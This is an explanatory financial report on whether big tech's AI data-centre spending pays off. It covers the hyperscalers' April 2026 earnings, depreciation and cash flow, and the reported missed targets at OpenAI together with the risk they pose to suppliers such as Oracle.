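# AI Profit Worries and the Big-Tech Earnings of Late April 2026

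## How AI spending reaches company profits

Four of the largest American technology companies, Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Meta (owner of Facebook and Instagram) and Microsoft, reported their January-to-March results on 29 April 2026. Analysts expected the four to spend more than $600 billion during 2026, most of it on data centres and chips for artificial intelligence, and investors wanted to know when that spending would produce profits. Apple, which spends far less on AI, reported a day later.

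Investors call the four "hyperscalers" because they run data centres on the largest scale. Krauskopf, writing for Reuters on the day of the results, put their spending for the year at over $600 billion. JPMorgan's estimate was as high as $660 billion, according to Edwards (2026) in *OpenAI CFO reportedly at odds with Sam Altman over missed revenue target*: $200 billion at Amazon, up to $185 billion at Alphabet, $140 billion at Microsoft and up to $135 billion at Meta. The bank also forecast a further rise of more than $210 billion in 2027, so any return visible in April had to be weighed against growing spending.

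### How the five companies earn money from AI

Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft rent out computing through Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Azure, respectively. A business that wants to train or run an AI model can pay to use their servers instead of buying its own. Spending on this business leads fairly directly to revenue, because the company builds a data centre and customers pay for time on the machines. The growth of the cloud division gives a rough idea of whether demand is keeping up with construction.

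Amazon's cloud business, AWS, brought in 18% of the company's sales in 2025 ($128.7 billion) but 57% of its operating income ($45.6 billion) (Amazon, 2026). Operating income is profit before interest, tax and gains on investments. Most of Amazon's other sales come from retail, where margins are much thinner.

Alphabet made more than 70% of its revenue from online advertising in 2025, according to its annual filing, and it also has a much smaller cloud business. Google Cloud charges customers by usage or subscription, and consumers can subscribe to use Alphabet's best Gemini models. Search, YouTube and Google Cloud share the same technical infrastructure, so an outsider cannot tell exactly how much of a new data centre earns cloud revenue and how much supports advertising.

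Besides Azure, Microsoft sells businesses an AI assistant, Copilot, for $30 a month. Only 3.3% of its more than 450 million enterprise customers subscribed, according to Reuters' *Big Tech investors to gauge payoff as AI spending set to hit* (2026). At full list price, those subscribers, about 15 million people, would bring in a little over $5 billion a year, which is small compared with the $140 billion that JPMorgan expected Microsoft to spend on AI data centres in 2026. Microsoft will also receive 20% of the revenue of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, through 2030. But OpenAI can now buy computing from Microsoft's competitors, which makes one of Azure's biggest sources of demand less secure.

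Meta sells advertising, and it uses AI to target advertisements better and reach more people with them. If this works, advertising sales should grow faster, but advertisers might also spend more for other reasons. Meta also has no income from renting out its servers to compare with their cost, so its spending is harder to judge than Amazon's. Meta lists "our reliance on advertising revenue" among the risks to its business. It is also a cloud customer of its rival Amazon, which announced an agreement under which Meta will use tens of millions of AWS processor cores for its AI work.

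Apple has mostly stayed out of the race to build data centres. *Big tech in focus as crunch quarterly numbers awaited*, a preview from the British investment platform AJ Bell, explained that Apple's capital spending is much lower because it relies on a partnership with Alphabet for the expensive part of AI. Apple's results depend above all on the iPhone, which brought in a record $85.3 billion in the previous quarter, so they were unlikely to show much about the return on data centres.

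### Their weight in the stock market

The S&P 500 is an index of about 500 large American companies, weighted by market value, and many pension and savings funds copy it. The four hyperscalers were together worth more than $10 trillion and made up 17% of the index, according to Krauskopf. MNI's *US Earnings Calendar Highlights (S&P 500)* (2026) put Alphabet at 5.84% of the index as of 10 April, Apple at 5.77%, Microsoft at 4.18%, Amazon at 3.86% and Meta at 2.42%. These weights add up to about 22%, but AJ Bell put the five companies' share at just over a quarter.

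*In the Shadows of Giants* (Edwards and Didio, 2026) calculates that the ten largest companies made up almost 40% of the index by mid-2025, a level last seen in the mid-1960s. If the four hyperscalers fall by 10% and all other shares stay flat, a saver's index fund loses about 1.7%.

In practice, the other shares would probably move, because hyperscaler spending is revenue for chipmakers, builders and equipment suppliers. An index of semiconductor shares had risen about 40% in 2026 by the time of the results. Walter Todd of the investment firm Greenwood Capital told Krauskopf that a cut in spending would probably set off a very negative reaction across AI shares, at least at first. Some shareholders of the four companies worried about higher spending, but lower spending would have hurt shareholders of the companies' suppliers.

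### Why profit can rise while cash falls

Capital expenditure, or capex, is money that a company spends on things it will use for years, such as buildings, chips and servers. The cash leaves when the company pays the supplier, but accountants deduct the price from profit gradually, over the years they expect the asset to be useful. Each year's deduction is called depreciation. Free cash flow is the cash that a company's operations bring in, minus capex. The company can use it to pay dividends, buy back shares or reduce debt.

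Suppose a company buys servers for $60 billion and expects to use them for six years. It pays the $60 billion at once, but depreciation lowers its profit by $10 billion a year for six years. If it expected the servers to last three years, it would spend the same cash, but depreciation would lower its profit by $20 billion a year.

Suppose also that the servers earn $15 billion a year after electricity, staff and other running costs. Before tax, the purchase lowers free cash flow in the first year by $45 billion (15 − 60). It raises profit by $5 billion if the servers are depreciated over six years (15 − 10), but lowers it by $5 billion if they are depreciated over three (15 − 20). A company can therefore legitimately report rising profit and falling free cash flow in the same year, and its estimate of how long the servers will last can determine whether the purchase appears profitable.

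The accountants' assumption about how long servers will last cannot change the final result, however. If servers bought for $60 billion earn $15 billion a year for six years, they bring in $90 billion, a gain of $30 billion. If they are useless after three years, they bring in $45 billion, and the company loses $15 billion.

Hyperscalers buy servers every year, so depreciation on new servers adds to depreciation on those bought earlier. The table shows a company that spends $60 billion each year and takes a full year's depreciation in the year of purchase.

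| Year | Cash spent ($bn) | Depreciation, six-year life ($bn) | Depreciation, three-year life ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 10 | 20 |
| 2 | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| 3 | 60 | 30 | 60 |
| 4 | 60 | 40 | 60 |
| 5 | 60 | 50 | 60 |
| 6 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

Spending stays flat throughout, yet on the six-year estimate the annual depreciation charge grows sixfold. When spending rises every year, as it did at the hyperscalers, the charge lags further behind it. Depreciation also begins only once an asset is in use, so the company has already spent cash on a half-built data centre, but that spending has not yet reduced its profit. For both reasons, the profits the companies reported in April 2026 included only a small part of the cost of that year's building. Most of it would reduce profits in later years.

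Amazon's net income rose from $59.2 billion in 2024 to $77.7 billion in 2025, while its free cash flow fell from $38.2 billion to $11.2 billion. Operations brought in more cash ($139.5 billion, up from $115.9 billion), but spending on property and equipment, after proceeds from sales and incentives, grew faster, from $77.7 billion to $128.3 billion. AI does not account for all of this spending, since Amazon also builds warehouses. Depreciation and similar charges in 2025 came to about $66 billion, roughly half of that spending. Investment gains can inflate net income, but operating income, which excludes them, also rose, from $68.6 billion to $80.0 billion.

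Analysts at Barclays expected capex at the four hyperscalers and the software company Oracle to climb from 50% of operating cash flow in 2024 to nearly 90% by 2027, Krauskopf reported. Joe Maginot of Madison Investments, which owns shares in Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, told Reuters that the economics of these businesses were changing, since they had once produced large amounts of free cash but now put nearly all of it into capex.

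Companies revise their estimates of how long equipment lasts. In January 2025 Meta (2025) lengthened the assumed life of some servers and network equipment to five and a half years, which it expected to reduce that year's depreciation by about $2.9 billion. The revision raised reported profit without changing what Meta had paid for the equipment. How long AI chips stay useful was disputed throughout 2026, and the answer considerably affects how far reported profits can be trusted.

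A chipmaker generally counts a sale as revenue when it delivers the chips, while the buyer spreads the cost over years. An AI building boom therefore raises suppliers' profits early and reduces buyers' profits later, which makes the stock market's combined earnings look stronger while the boom lasts.

### Run rates and backlogs

Because the costs come first, companies like to point to revenue they expect. Annualised revenue, or the run rate, is the revenue of a recent month or quarter scaled up to a full year. Google Cloud finished 2025 with a run rate of over $70 billion, according to Alphabet's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). InvestmentNews' *Microsoft, Meta, Alphabet, Amazon, report earnings* (2026) reported that Microsoft put the run rate of its AI business at $37 billion in April. For a business that is growing quickly, the run rate is more up to date than last year's revenue, but it is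 also higher than the business has yet earned in any year. AWS's sales in the last quarter of 2025 give a run rate of $142 billion, while its actual sales for the year were $128.7 billion. A run rate also leaves out costs, so a business with a large one can still be making a loss.

A backlog is the value of signed contracts that a company has not yet fulfilled or counted as revenue. Amazon's cloud backlog was $244 billion before the April results, according to AJ Bell, or nearly two years of AWS sales at the 2025 rate. A backlog is better evidence of demand than a forecast because customers have committed to buy, but the company still depends on those customers being able to pay.

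### Why a share can fall after good results

Before each set of results, investors have two kinds of forecast. Guidance is a company's own public forecast of its revenue, costs or capex. Consensus is the average of outside analysts' forecasts. When the press reports that a company "beat" or "missed", it usually means compared with consensus.

Guidance and consensus can differ. Microsoft's guidance for cloud growth was 37% to 38%, according to AJ Bell, while the consensus for Azure cited by Reuters was 40%. Exchange rates may explain some of the gap, but a company could still meet its guidance and disappoint investors. The same consensus figures put growth at 25% for AWS and 50.1% for Google Cloud, both faster than in the previous quarter, so a company that only maintained its previous pace would have fallen short of expectations.

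A share price is roughly what investors will pay today for the profits and cash they expect a company to produce. Expected good news is already in the price, so only surprises should move it. Suppose investors expect a company to earn $10 a share next year and pay 25 times that, or $250. The company then reports an excellent quarter but also announces more spending on servers. Investors work out that depreciation on those servers will reduce next year's earnings to $9 a share. If they still pay 25 times earnings, the share price falls 10% to $225 despite the excellent quarter. Investors may also pay a lower multiple, even if they accept the earnings forecast, because they decide the profits have become riskier or more distant.

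Expectations were high in late April. The S&P 500 had risen 12% from its low on 30 March to 23 April, according to Reuters' *Wall St Week Ahead* (2026). *Wall Street Biggest Tech Earnings To Show Recent Rally Direction* (Ranasinghe, 2026) reported that Alphabet, Amazon and Meta had each gained more than 25% since that low. Beating analysts' consensus forecasts was also common, as 82% of the S&P 500 companies that had reported by 23 April had done so. Anthony Saglimbene, a strategist at the financial firm Ameriprise, told Reuters that the big technology companies would "have to wow investors" for their shares to go higher.

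Option prices show roughly how large a share-price move traders expected. An option, which gives the right to buy or sell a share at a fixed price, costs more when traders expect the price to move a lot in either direction. Krauskopf reported that before the results, options implied moves of about 4% for Amazon and 7.1% for Meta, less than their average moves of 6% and 8.4% after the previous twelve reports. Meta's shares then fell more than 6% in after-hours trading, according to Gerut (2026), even though the company had earned $10.44 a share against a consensus forecast of $6.67 in FactSet's *Earnings Insight* (2026). Much of that difference came from a one-off tax benefit.

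## Investor doubts from October 2025 to mid-April 2026

At the end of October 2025, Meta reported record quarterly revenue and forecast "notably larger" capital spending. The next day its shares fell 11.3%, their biggest one-day drop in three years, according to RTHK's *Wall Street indexes fall as Meta, Microsoft drag* (2025). A one-off tax charge had cut that quarter's profit, but Jones and Hawker, in *Tech giants' earnings season*, attributed the fall to the spending.

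### October 2025

Alphabet and Microsoft reported at the same time as Meta, but investors reacted quite differently to the three companies. Together they had spent $78 billion on capex in one quarter, 89% more than a year earlier, according to Bloomberg's *Meta, Microsoft Test Investors With AI-Fueled Spending Surge* (2025).

Alphabet raised its 2025 capex forecast from $85 billion to between $91 billion and $93 billion. Its finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, told investors to expect "a significant increase" in 2026, Fortune (2025) reported. Alphabet's shares still closed 2.5% higher the next day. Microsoft's shares closed 2.9% lower, although its revenue had grown 18% and its operating income 24%. In July it had forecast spending of $30 billion for the quarter, but it spent $34.9 billion, according to Kiplinger's *Stocks Sink with Meta, Microsoft*. Amazon said it would spend $125 billion in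 2025 and reported that AWS sales had grown 20.2%, to $33 billion.

Alphabet was spending more than Meta, so the amount alone cannot explain why Meta's shares fell and Alphabet's rose. The Barron's article *Meta Faces a Sudden Reckoning* pointed to cash flow and cloud customers. Alphabet's free cash flow over the previous twelve months had risen 32%, while Meta's had fallen 14%. Google Cloud's revenue had just grown 34%, while Meta had no cloud customers. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that the company should build early because its existing services could use any surplus capacity. Russ Mould, investment director at AJ Bell, was not entirely convinced that this justified spending tens of billions.

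Microsoft's shares also fell, despite its cloud business, after the company overshot its own forecast by almost $5 billion. The drop was smaller than Meta's.

### Oracle and its lenders

Shares in Oracle, a database company that had become a large builder of data centres, fell 11% on 11 December. The day before, Oracle had reported quarterly revenue of $16.06 billion, less than 1% below the consensus of $16.21 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Shares of Oracle slide 10% on revenue miss and rising capital expenditures* (2025). Earnings per share were well above consensus, though Oracle had a $2.7 billion gain from selling its stake in a chipmaker.

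Oracle's spending was much further from expectations than its revenue. *Oracle slides by most since January on mounting AI spending* (Ford and King, 2025) reported capex of about $12 billion for the quarter, when analysts had expected $8.25 billion. Oracle also raised its capex forecast for the financial year ending in May 2026 by $15 billion, to about $50 billion. Its free cash flow was minus $10 billion and its debt was about $106 billion. Its backlog of $523 billion was slightly larger than analysts expected, but Oracle had to build the data centres before it could collect that money.

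Most of the extra capex was for data centres that would serve OpenAI (Roytburg, 2025, *Oracle's collapsing stock shows the AI boom is running into two hard limits*). Oracle was therefore borrowing to build for a customer that was losing money.

Lenders judge such a plan mostly by the chance of default, because if the data centres turn out to be very profitable, shareholders keep the gains and lenders receive only their interest and their money back. After Oracle's results, the cost of insuring its debt for five years rose to about 1.41% of the sum insured per year, the highest since April 2009. Some of the company's newer bonds traded as if they were below investment grade. Moody's, the credit rating agency, had already changed its outlook for Oracle from stable to negative, according to Quartz.

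This matters because a company that depends on borrowing has to keep going back to its lenders. If Oracle had to refinance $100 billion of debt at an interest rate one percentage point higher, it would pay another $1 billion a year for no additional computing capacity. Delays add to the problem because interest accrues while a site is unfinished. Bloomberg reported that week that Oracle had postponed some of OpenAI's data centres from 2027 to 2028 because of shortages of labour and materials. Oracle denied any delay at sites it needed to meet its contracts. Its principal financial officer, Doug Kehring, said Oracle leased its land, buildings and power, and paid nothing on those leases until the owners delivered a finished data centre. That arrangement reduces the cost of a delay, but Oracle would still have to wait for the revenue.

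The four hyperscalers were financially stronger than Oracle. Their credit ratings were in the AA or A range, against Oracle's BBB, and they could pay for much more of their construction from operating cash flow. But they were borrowing too. Bank of America counted about $121 billion of bonds that the four and Oracle had issued in 2025 to pay for data centres, far more than in earlier years.

### The first spending plans for 2026

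Microsoft and Meta next reported earnings on 28 January 2026, and this time investors favored Meta. Its shares rose 10% the next day, while Microsoft's fell 10%, erasing more than $350 billion in market value, according to Reuters' *Microsoft plunges, Meta rallies as investors demand AI payoffs* (2026).

Meta had announced capex of up to $135 billion for 2026, as much as 87% more than in 2025. It had no cloud business and expected its total expenses to rise by as much as 43%. But its revenue had grown 24% in the previous quarter, and it forecast growth of up to 33% in the current one. John Belton, a portfolio manager at Gabelli Funds, told Reuters that investors would normally have worried about the spending but that the revenue forecast was large. LPL Research's *Hyperscalers Plan to Live Up to Their Name* (2026) credited Meta's free cash flow instead. That is harder to reconcile with October,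 when Barron's attributed a drop in Meta's shares to its falling free cash flow. The revenue forecast better explains investors' reaction because it was new.

Microsoft's capex had risen 66%, to $37.5 billion in the quarter, while Azure's growth had slowed slightly, to 39%. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said Azure would have grown more than 40% if it had received all the company's newest AI chips, but Microsoft kept some for its own products. By her account, customers wanted more computing than Microsoft could sell them, which is a better problem than weak demand. But the chips Microsoft kept were producing no cloud revenue.

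A new disclosure about Microsoft's backlog worried investors more. *Microsoft's $440 billion wipeout, and investors angry about OpenAI's debt, explained* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that OpenAI accounted for about 45% of the $625 billion total. That share was roughly $280 billion, or 14 times OpenAI's 2025 revenue of just over $20 billion. OpenAI had committed about $1.4 trillion to suppliers of computing and energy, so it could pay Microsoft only if its revenue grew enormously or investors kept funding it. Microsoft was one of those investors. Critics called such deals circular because a supplier invests in a customer, which spends the money on the supplier's products, so the resulting sales are weaker evidence of outside demand.

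A week later, Alphabet said it expected to spend $175 billion to $185 billion in 2026, while analysts had forecast $119.5 billion, according to *Alphabet shares drop amid increasing AI fears* (2026). Its shares fell 0.55% on 5 February. The Standard's *Wall Street ends sharply down as AI worries weigh* reported that the S&P 500 fell 1.23% that day, so Alphabet fell less than the market after announcing a budget about 50% above expectations.

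That evening Amazon announced the largest spending plan of all, $200 billion, compared with about $130 billion in 2025. Analysts had expected about $150 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon Falls Most Since August on $200 Billion Spending Vow* (2026). The shares fell as much as 9% during the day on 6 February, and their drop that day was the largest in six months.

Amazon's surprise was smaller than Alphabet's relative to forecasts, but its shares fell much more. The most obvious difference was in cloud revenue, which had risen 48% at Google Cloud and 24% at AWS. Oninvest's *Amazon didn't impress the market with the report* noted that Gil Luria, an analyst at DA Davidson, attributed the fall to capex growing faster than AWS revenue. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, replied that a given percentage is harder for AWS to reach because it is much larger than its rivals. At the run rates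 of late 2025, AWS was adding more revenue despite its slower growth, with quarterly revenue up about $7 billion from a year earlier, compared with a little under $6 billion at Google Cloud. But Amazon was also adding $70 billion to its annual capex, and the larger increase in sales did not settle whether the return on that money would be good.

Analysts at the research firm MoffettNathanson thought Amazon was unlikely to spend so much without signs of demand, but warned that "the margin of error is shrinking", according to Reuters' *Amazon shares slide as $200 billion outlay fans fears over AI returns* (2026). Some investors recalled the dot-com boom, when many of the companies that paid to build the infrastructure of the modern internet earned only modest returns.

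Capex was only one of the things moving these shares. Investors had begun to fear that AI tools would replace ordinary business software, and the S&P 500's software and services companies, which include Microsoft, had lost about $1 trillion in value since 28 January. Amazon's shares fell 4.4% on 5 February before the company published its results.

By mid-February the concern extended to the hyperscalers' cash. Analysts at the investment bank Evercore calculated that the companies' expected free cash flow for the next twelve months had fallen below its 2022 low, and called the drop a "yellow flag", Fortune (2026) reported. They thought Amazon's free cash flow would probably be negative in 2026. Together the hyperscalers now had more debt than cash, although their debt was still below the median for S&P 500 companies.

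### Guidance and forecasts before 29 April

The companies kept these plans until they revised their guidance with the April results. Microsoft had given no figure for 2026, so JPMorgan calculated its $660 billion total from its own estimate for Microsoft and the top of each range the other companies had published.

| Company | Guidance for 2026, low ($bn) | Guidance for 2026, high ($bn) |
|---|---|---|
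| Amazon | 200 | 200 |
| Alphabet | 175 | 185 |
| Meta | 115 | 135 |
| Microsoft | none given | none given |
| Total without Microsoft | 490 | 520 |

Futurum's *AI Capex 2026* (2026) put Microsoft's capital spending at $120 billion or more, while the average analyst forecast just before the April results was $152 billion, according to Tom's Hardware (2026). Microsoft would spend $150 billion over four quarters at the level it reported in January, so the higher figure required almost no further growth. The four companies' total could range from $610 billion to $672 billion, depending on the estimate used for Microsoft and the ends of the ranges used for Alphabet and Meta.

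This explains most of the disagreement among published totals. A JPMorgan report of 5 February put the four companies' 2026 spending at $645 billion, 56% more than in 2025, according to Deep News' *Tech Giants' Massive AI Investments Threaten to Deplete Cash Reserves* (2026). On 24 April, S&P Global (2026) gave a consensus estimate of $622 billion for the hyperscalers, up from $379 billion. Larger totals often covered more companies. Futurum's estimate of $660 billion to $690 billion included $50 billion for Oracle. The Motley Fool (2026) reported that Jamie Dimon, JPMorgan's chief executive, wrote to shareholders in April that the five largest hyperscalers would spend $725 billion.

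### Record share prices during a war

Despite the doubts of February, share prices reached record highs by mid-April. With the United States at war with Iran, the S&P 500 had fallen nearly 10% below its January record by late March. It then recovered on hopes of peace and set a new record on 15 April, according to the Associated Press (2026). BNN Bloomberg's *Wall Street sets another record after U.S. stocks tick higher* (2026) reported that the index rose again the next day, its 11th gain in 12 days.

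Chipmakers' shares rose fastest. By 24 April the Philadelphia semiconductor index had gained for 18 sessions in a row, its longest run ever, according to Virginia Business. Intel's shares jumped 23.6% that day after strong results and passed their dot-com peak of 2000 (Choe, 2026, *Intel's blowout quarter just sparked its best day since 1987*). The S&P 500 closed at about 7,165, another record.

The war had not ended, however. The Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the Gulf's oil leaves, was still shut, and American crude reached $99.93 a barrel on 28 April. Expensive oil can keep inflation and interest rates high, and high interest rates reduce what investors will pay for profits that are years away, such as those expected from data centres still under construction.

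Memory chips had also become much more expensive, which helped their makers but raised the cost of servers. If memory makes up a fifth of a server's cost and its price doubles, the server costs 20% more with no gain in performance. A hyperscaler that raised its capex guidance in April might therefore be paying more for the same capacity, and investors would need to know how much of any increase came from higher prices.

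The rally had lifted the five companies unevenly. Morningstar's *Get ready for major US tech earnings starting tomorrow morning* listed these changes in their share prices just before the results:

| Company | Past month | 2026 to date | Past year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | +27.7% | +12.0% | +118.7% |
| Amazon | +31.0% | +13.1% | +39.1% |
| Apple | +7.6% | −1.5% | +27.8% |
| Meta | +29.1% | +2.9% | +23.8% |
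| Microsoft | +19.1% | −12.0% | +9.5% |

Amazon's shares had more than recovered from their February fall, while Microsoft's were still well below their price at the start of the year. Alphabet's had more than doubled in twelve months, so investors were already paying for much future growth.

### What analysts wanted to see

AJ Bell's preview quoted Darrell Cronk, chief investment officer at Wells Fargo, who described the mood as "show me the money". Analysts differed over what evidence would be enough. Most looked for faster growth in the businesses that use AI, which is easier to find in company accounts than AI profit. Siebert set a stricter test in its brokerage note of 29 April, *Wall Street Misread the OpenAI Story*. It dismissed results slightly above consensus forecasts and asked whether AI sales were widening margins at Azure and AWS. Growth alone would not pass that test, since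 a cloud company can grow by underpricing its computing.

Analysts expected Alphabet's revenue to grow by about 20%, according to The Free Press Journal (2026). Malik Ahmed Khan of Morningstar expected "breakneck growth" at Google Cloud, partly from sales of Alphabet's own AI chips to labs such as Anthropic. He also planned to watch profit margins, because depreciation on earlier construction was starting to appear in the accounts. Khan thought strong demand might lead Alphabet to raise its capex forecast slightly. Investors who had sold Amazon shares in February might see such an increase as bad news.

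Investors were judging Amazon on AWS's growth, its backlog and how quickly it was adding capacity. Morningstar's analysts complained that Amazon disclosed little and said that even a remark about whether projects were on schedule would help. They also wanted to know whether the $200 billion plan was still in place, and they expected depreciation to weigh on AWS's margins.

The January questions about Microsoft were still open. Managers had repeatedly postponed the date when Azure would have enough capacity, and Dan Romanoff of Morningstar called Microsoft's use of chips for its own products "the big controversy", as Financial Express' *Can Alphabet, Meta, and Amazon justify the sky-high spend* reported. Investors also wanted to see demand from customers other than OpenAI and more Copilot subscribers. Meanwhile, S&P Global's consensus forecast for revenue from Azure's AI services in the financial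 year ending in June had risen from $18.8 billion in January to $23.4 billion.

Meta could offer only indirect proof that AI was making it money. Morningstar expected Meta's advertising revenue to grow by nearly 30% and wanted the company to explain clearly how AI contributed, whether through better targeting, better recommendations or tools for making advertisements. For Apple, the analysts asked mainly about iPhone sales, growth in China and whether the company could reach the record gross margin it had forecast despite memory prices.

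## The report on OpenAI's missed targets, 27 and 28 April

On the evening of Monday, 27 April, two days before the hyperscalers' results, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had missed its own targets for users and revenue. OpenAI was a private company and published no quarterly accounts, so outsiders had little to check the story against. Several listed companies were building data centres assuming OpenAI would pay for them, and their shares fell the next day.

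### What the Journal reported

OpenAI aimed for ChatGPT to reach one billion weekly users by the end of 2025, but had still not announced reaching that number by late April 2026. ChatGPT also missed its 2025 revenue target as Google's Gemini took market share, according to Mint's *OpenAI Misses Key Revenue, User Targets in High-Stakes Sprint Toward IPO*, a reprint of the Journal's article. In early 2026, OpenAI missed several monthly revenue targets after losing ground in coding and among business customers to Anthropic, the maker of Claude. Too many subscribers were also cancelling.

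Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, had told other company leaders that OpenAI might not be able to pay for future computing contracts if its revenue did not grow fast enough. The board had begun examining the data-centre deals more closely. Directors questioned why the chief executive, Sam Altman, was seeking even more computing power while the business was slowing.

The reporters attributed all this to unnamed "people familiar with the matter" or with OpenAI's finances, and gave no figure for the size of any revenue miss. Gene Munster, whose firm Deepwater Asset Management owns a stake in OpenAI, told Roytburg (2026), in *OpenAI's bad week misses the point, says tech analyst Gene Munster*, that it was unclear whether OpenAI had missed its ordinary internal projections or more ambitious stretch targets. Missing a stretch target by 2% is very different from missing a budget by 20%.

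Some of the story had already been reported. In February, The Information's *OpenAI's GPT-5 Dip* (2026) had described the missed user goal and put ChatGPT's weekly users at a record 910 million. Growth had slowed after the troubled release of GPT-5 in August 2025, but OpenAI's leaders told investors that it had since recovered. The Information later reported that ChatGPT came close to a billion weekly users only in late July 2026. Three weeks before the Journal's article, The Information's *OpenAI's Never-Ending Soap Opera* (2026) had also described Friar's concerns about OpenAI's server commitments and its readiness to go public.

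The main news on 27 April was therefore the missed monthly revenue targets and the board's questions. These were also the claims with the least support from earlier reporting.

### OpenAI's reply

In a joint statement to the Journal, Altman and Friar said they were "totally aligned on buying as much compute as we can" and called any suggestion of a split "ridiculous". The next day OpenAI told Bloomberg that the article was "prime clickbait" and that the company was "firing on all cylinders", according to SiliconANGLE's *Chip stocks drop on report OpenAI missed ChatGPT growth targets* (2026).

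The Next Web's *OpenAI called the growth report clickbait* pointed out that OpenAI had not rebutted the specific claims. Friar could agree with Altman about buying computing power and still worry about the cost. Suppliers already knew that OpenAI wanted to buy, but the joint statement did not help them judge whether it could pay.

OpenAI was still growing. It had nine million paying business users, four times as many as in September 2025, and 50 million paying subscribers. Business customers brought in more than 40% of its revenue.

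### Missed targets and rising revenue

A company can miss a revenue target while its revenue rises quickly. If it plans to grow from $2.0 billion a month to $2.4 billion and reaches $2.2 billion, it has grown by 10% and missed its target by about 8%.

OpenAI seems to have been in this position. Fortune (2026) reported that its annualised revenue passed $20 billion in 2025, up from roughly $6 billion a year earlier, and SiliconANGLE put it at $24 billion in late March. If it was near $20 billion at the end of December, it grew by about a fifth in three months, a pace that would double revenue in a year. Later figures from the research firm Sacra show quarterly revenue still rising, from $5.7 billion in the first quarter to $6.7 billion in the second. Reports of stalled growth, including Forlini's (2026) *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut*,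 came only in December.

OpenAI's total revenue for 2025 was about $13.1 billion, well above a target of $10 billion, according to TelecomLive's *OpenAI reduces spending plan by $800 billion*. The Journal's claim about 2025 concerned ChatGPT alone, so both reports can be true. In February 2026 OpenAI also raised its revenue forecasts through 2030 by a total of $141 billion, according to the headline of The Information's *OpenAI Boosts Revenue Forecasts Through 2030 by $141 Billion*. The Journal did not report whether the missed monthly targets were set before or after that increase, and missing a newly raised target would be less alarming.

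OpenAI had signed contracts that only made sense if its revenue grew roughly as planned, so slightly slower growth was a more serious problem for it than for most companies.

### The commitments against revenue and cash

The Journal put OpenAI's future spending commitments at about $600 billion. In November 2025, Altman had written that OpenAI was "looking at commitments of about $1.4 trillion over the next 8 years" (Bort, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI has $20B ARR*). By February 2026, the company had told investors it planned to spend about $600 billion on computing by 2030.

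The two figures cover different periods. Altman's figure averages $175 billion a year, while $600 billion over 2026 to 2030 averages $120 billion. OpenAI had therefore cut its planned annual spending by about a third, although the total fell by more than half. Bloomberg still cited the old figure on 28 April, in Business Standard's *OpenAI missed sales, user targets, fueling spending concerns* (2026).

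Either total far exceeded OpenAI's revenue, and investors had been asking about the gap since at least the previous autumn. When the investor Brad Gerstner asked how a company with a reported $13 billion of annual revenue could commit to spending $1.4 trillion, Altman replied that revenue was "well more" than $13 billion, Ma (2025) reported. OpenAI's revenue target for 2026 was $30 billion, and it expected to use up $25 billion of cash that year, compared with $8 billion in 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI misses revenue targets as Anthropic and Google close in*. It aimed for more than $280 billion of revenue in 2030.

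To get from $30 billion to $280 billion in four years, OpenAI would have to grow by about 75% a year. The table compares that path with growth of 50% a year, which would still be exceptionally fast for a company of its size.

| Year | Revenue at 75% growth ($bn) | Revenue at 50% growth ($bn) |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 30 | 30 |
| 2027 | 52 | 45 |
| 2028 | 92 | 68 |
| 2029 | 160 | 101 |
| 2030 | 280 | 152 |
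| Total | 614 | 396 |

Even if OpenAI met its goals, its revenue over the five years would barely cover $600 billion of computing, leaving almost nothing for salaries and other costs. At 50% growth, it would take in about $218 billion less. A modest shortfall early in 2026 could therefore worry a finance chief. Little revenue is lost in the first year, but if slower growth continues, the gap becomes very large by the time the biggest bills are due.

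Investors would have to cover the difference in the meantime. OpenAI had recently raised $122 billion, the largest funding round in Silicon Valley's history. The Journal reported that OpenAI expected to use up that amount within three years even if it met its revenue targets, and that some of the money was conditional. OpenAI would spend more than $200 billion before it began to generate cash, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Leaders At Odds Over IPO Plans*, a summary of The Information's reporting. The new funding would cover at most about three-fifths of that. The rest would have to come from later funding rounds, lenders or a stock market listing, which Altman wanted by the end of 2026 and Friar thought premature. Missed targets make all of these harder, because they reduce OpenAI's income and make investors warier of supplying cash.

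Altman's argument for buying so much computing was that a shortage of it was the main limit on OpenAI's growth, a view he had long held. That spring several AI companies, including Anthropic, were rationing access or suffering outages. Buying late is also expensive. OpenAI's margins fell in 2025 because it had to buy costlier computing at the last minute, according to Zitron's *OpenAI CFO Doesn't Believe Company Ready For IPO*, which cites The Information. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that some companies had pulled "the risk dial too far". OpenAI replied in a memo to investors that Anthropic's caution now looked like a failure to see how fast demand would arrive.

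Anthropic's growth weakens that reply. Despite the shortages, its annualised revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $30 billion in April, above OpenAI's. Also, a company that buys too little computing loses customers and pays high prices for extra capacity, but one that commits to too much may be unable to pay its bills.

### From OpenAI to its suppliers

OpenAI was not publicly traded, so its troubles could affect the stock market only through other companies. The most important of these was Oracle, whose contract with OpenAI was worth $300 billion over five years, about half of the $600 billion. The venture capitalist Tunguz broke this down as $60 billion a year from 2027 to 2031. Each year's payment would be twice the revenue OpenAI hoped to earn in 2026.

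Most of the capacity OpenAI was paying for did not exist yet. At the largest site, in Abilene, Texas, two of eight buildings were operating in March. Oracle was borrowing heavily to finish sites like it. CoreWeave, a smaller company that rents out AI chips, had contracts with OpenAI worth about $22 billion in total.

Suppose a supplier borrows $40 billion at 6% interest to build a data centre. Its customer agrees to pay $12 billion a year for five years, and running the site costs $2 billion a year. If the customer pays in full, the supplier has $10 billion a year for its lenders, clears the debt during the fifth year and has nearly $3 billion left over. If the customer can pay only half, the supplier has $4 billion a year for its lenders, of which $2.4 billion goes to interest in the first year. After five years, it still owes about $31 billion on a data centre with five-year-old chips.

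The supplier could try to find another tenant, which would probably have been easy in April 2026, when computing was scarce and its price was rising. Finding one would be much harder in 2028 if several AI companies cut back together, because every supplier would be looking for tenants. The supplier can also stop work on unfinished buildings, but it does not recover what it has already spent on them.

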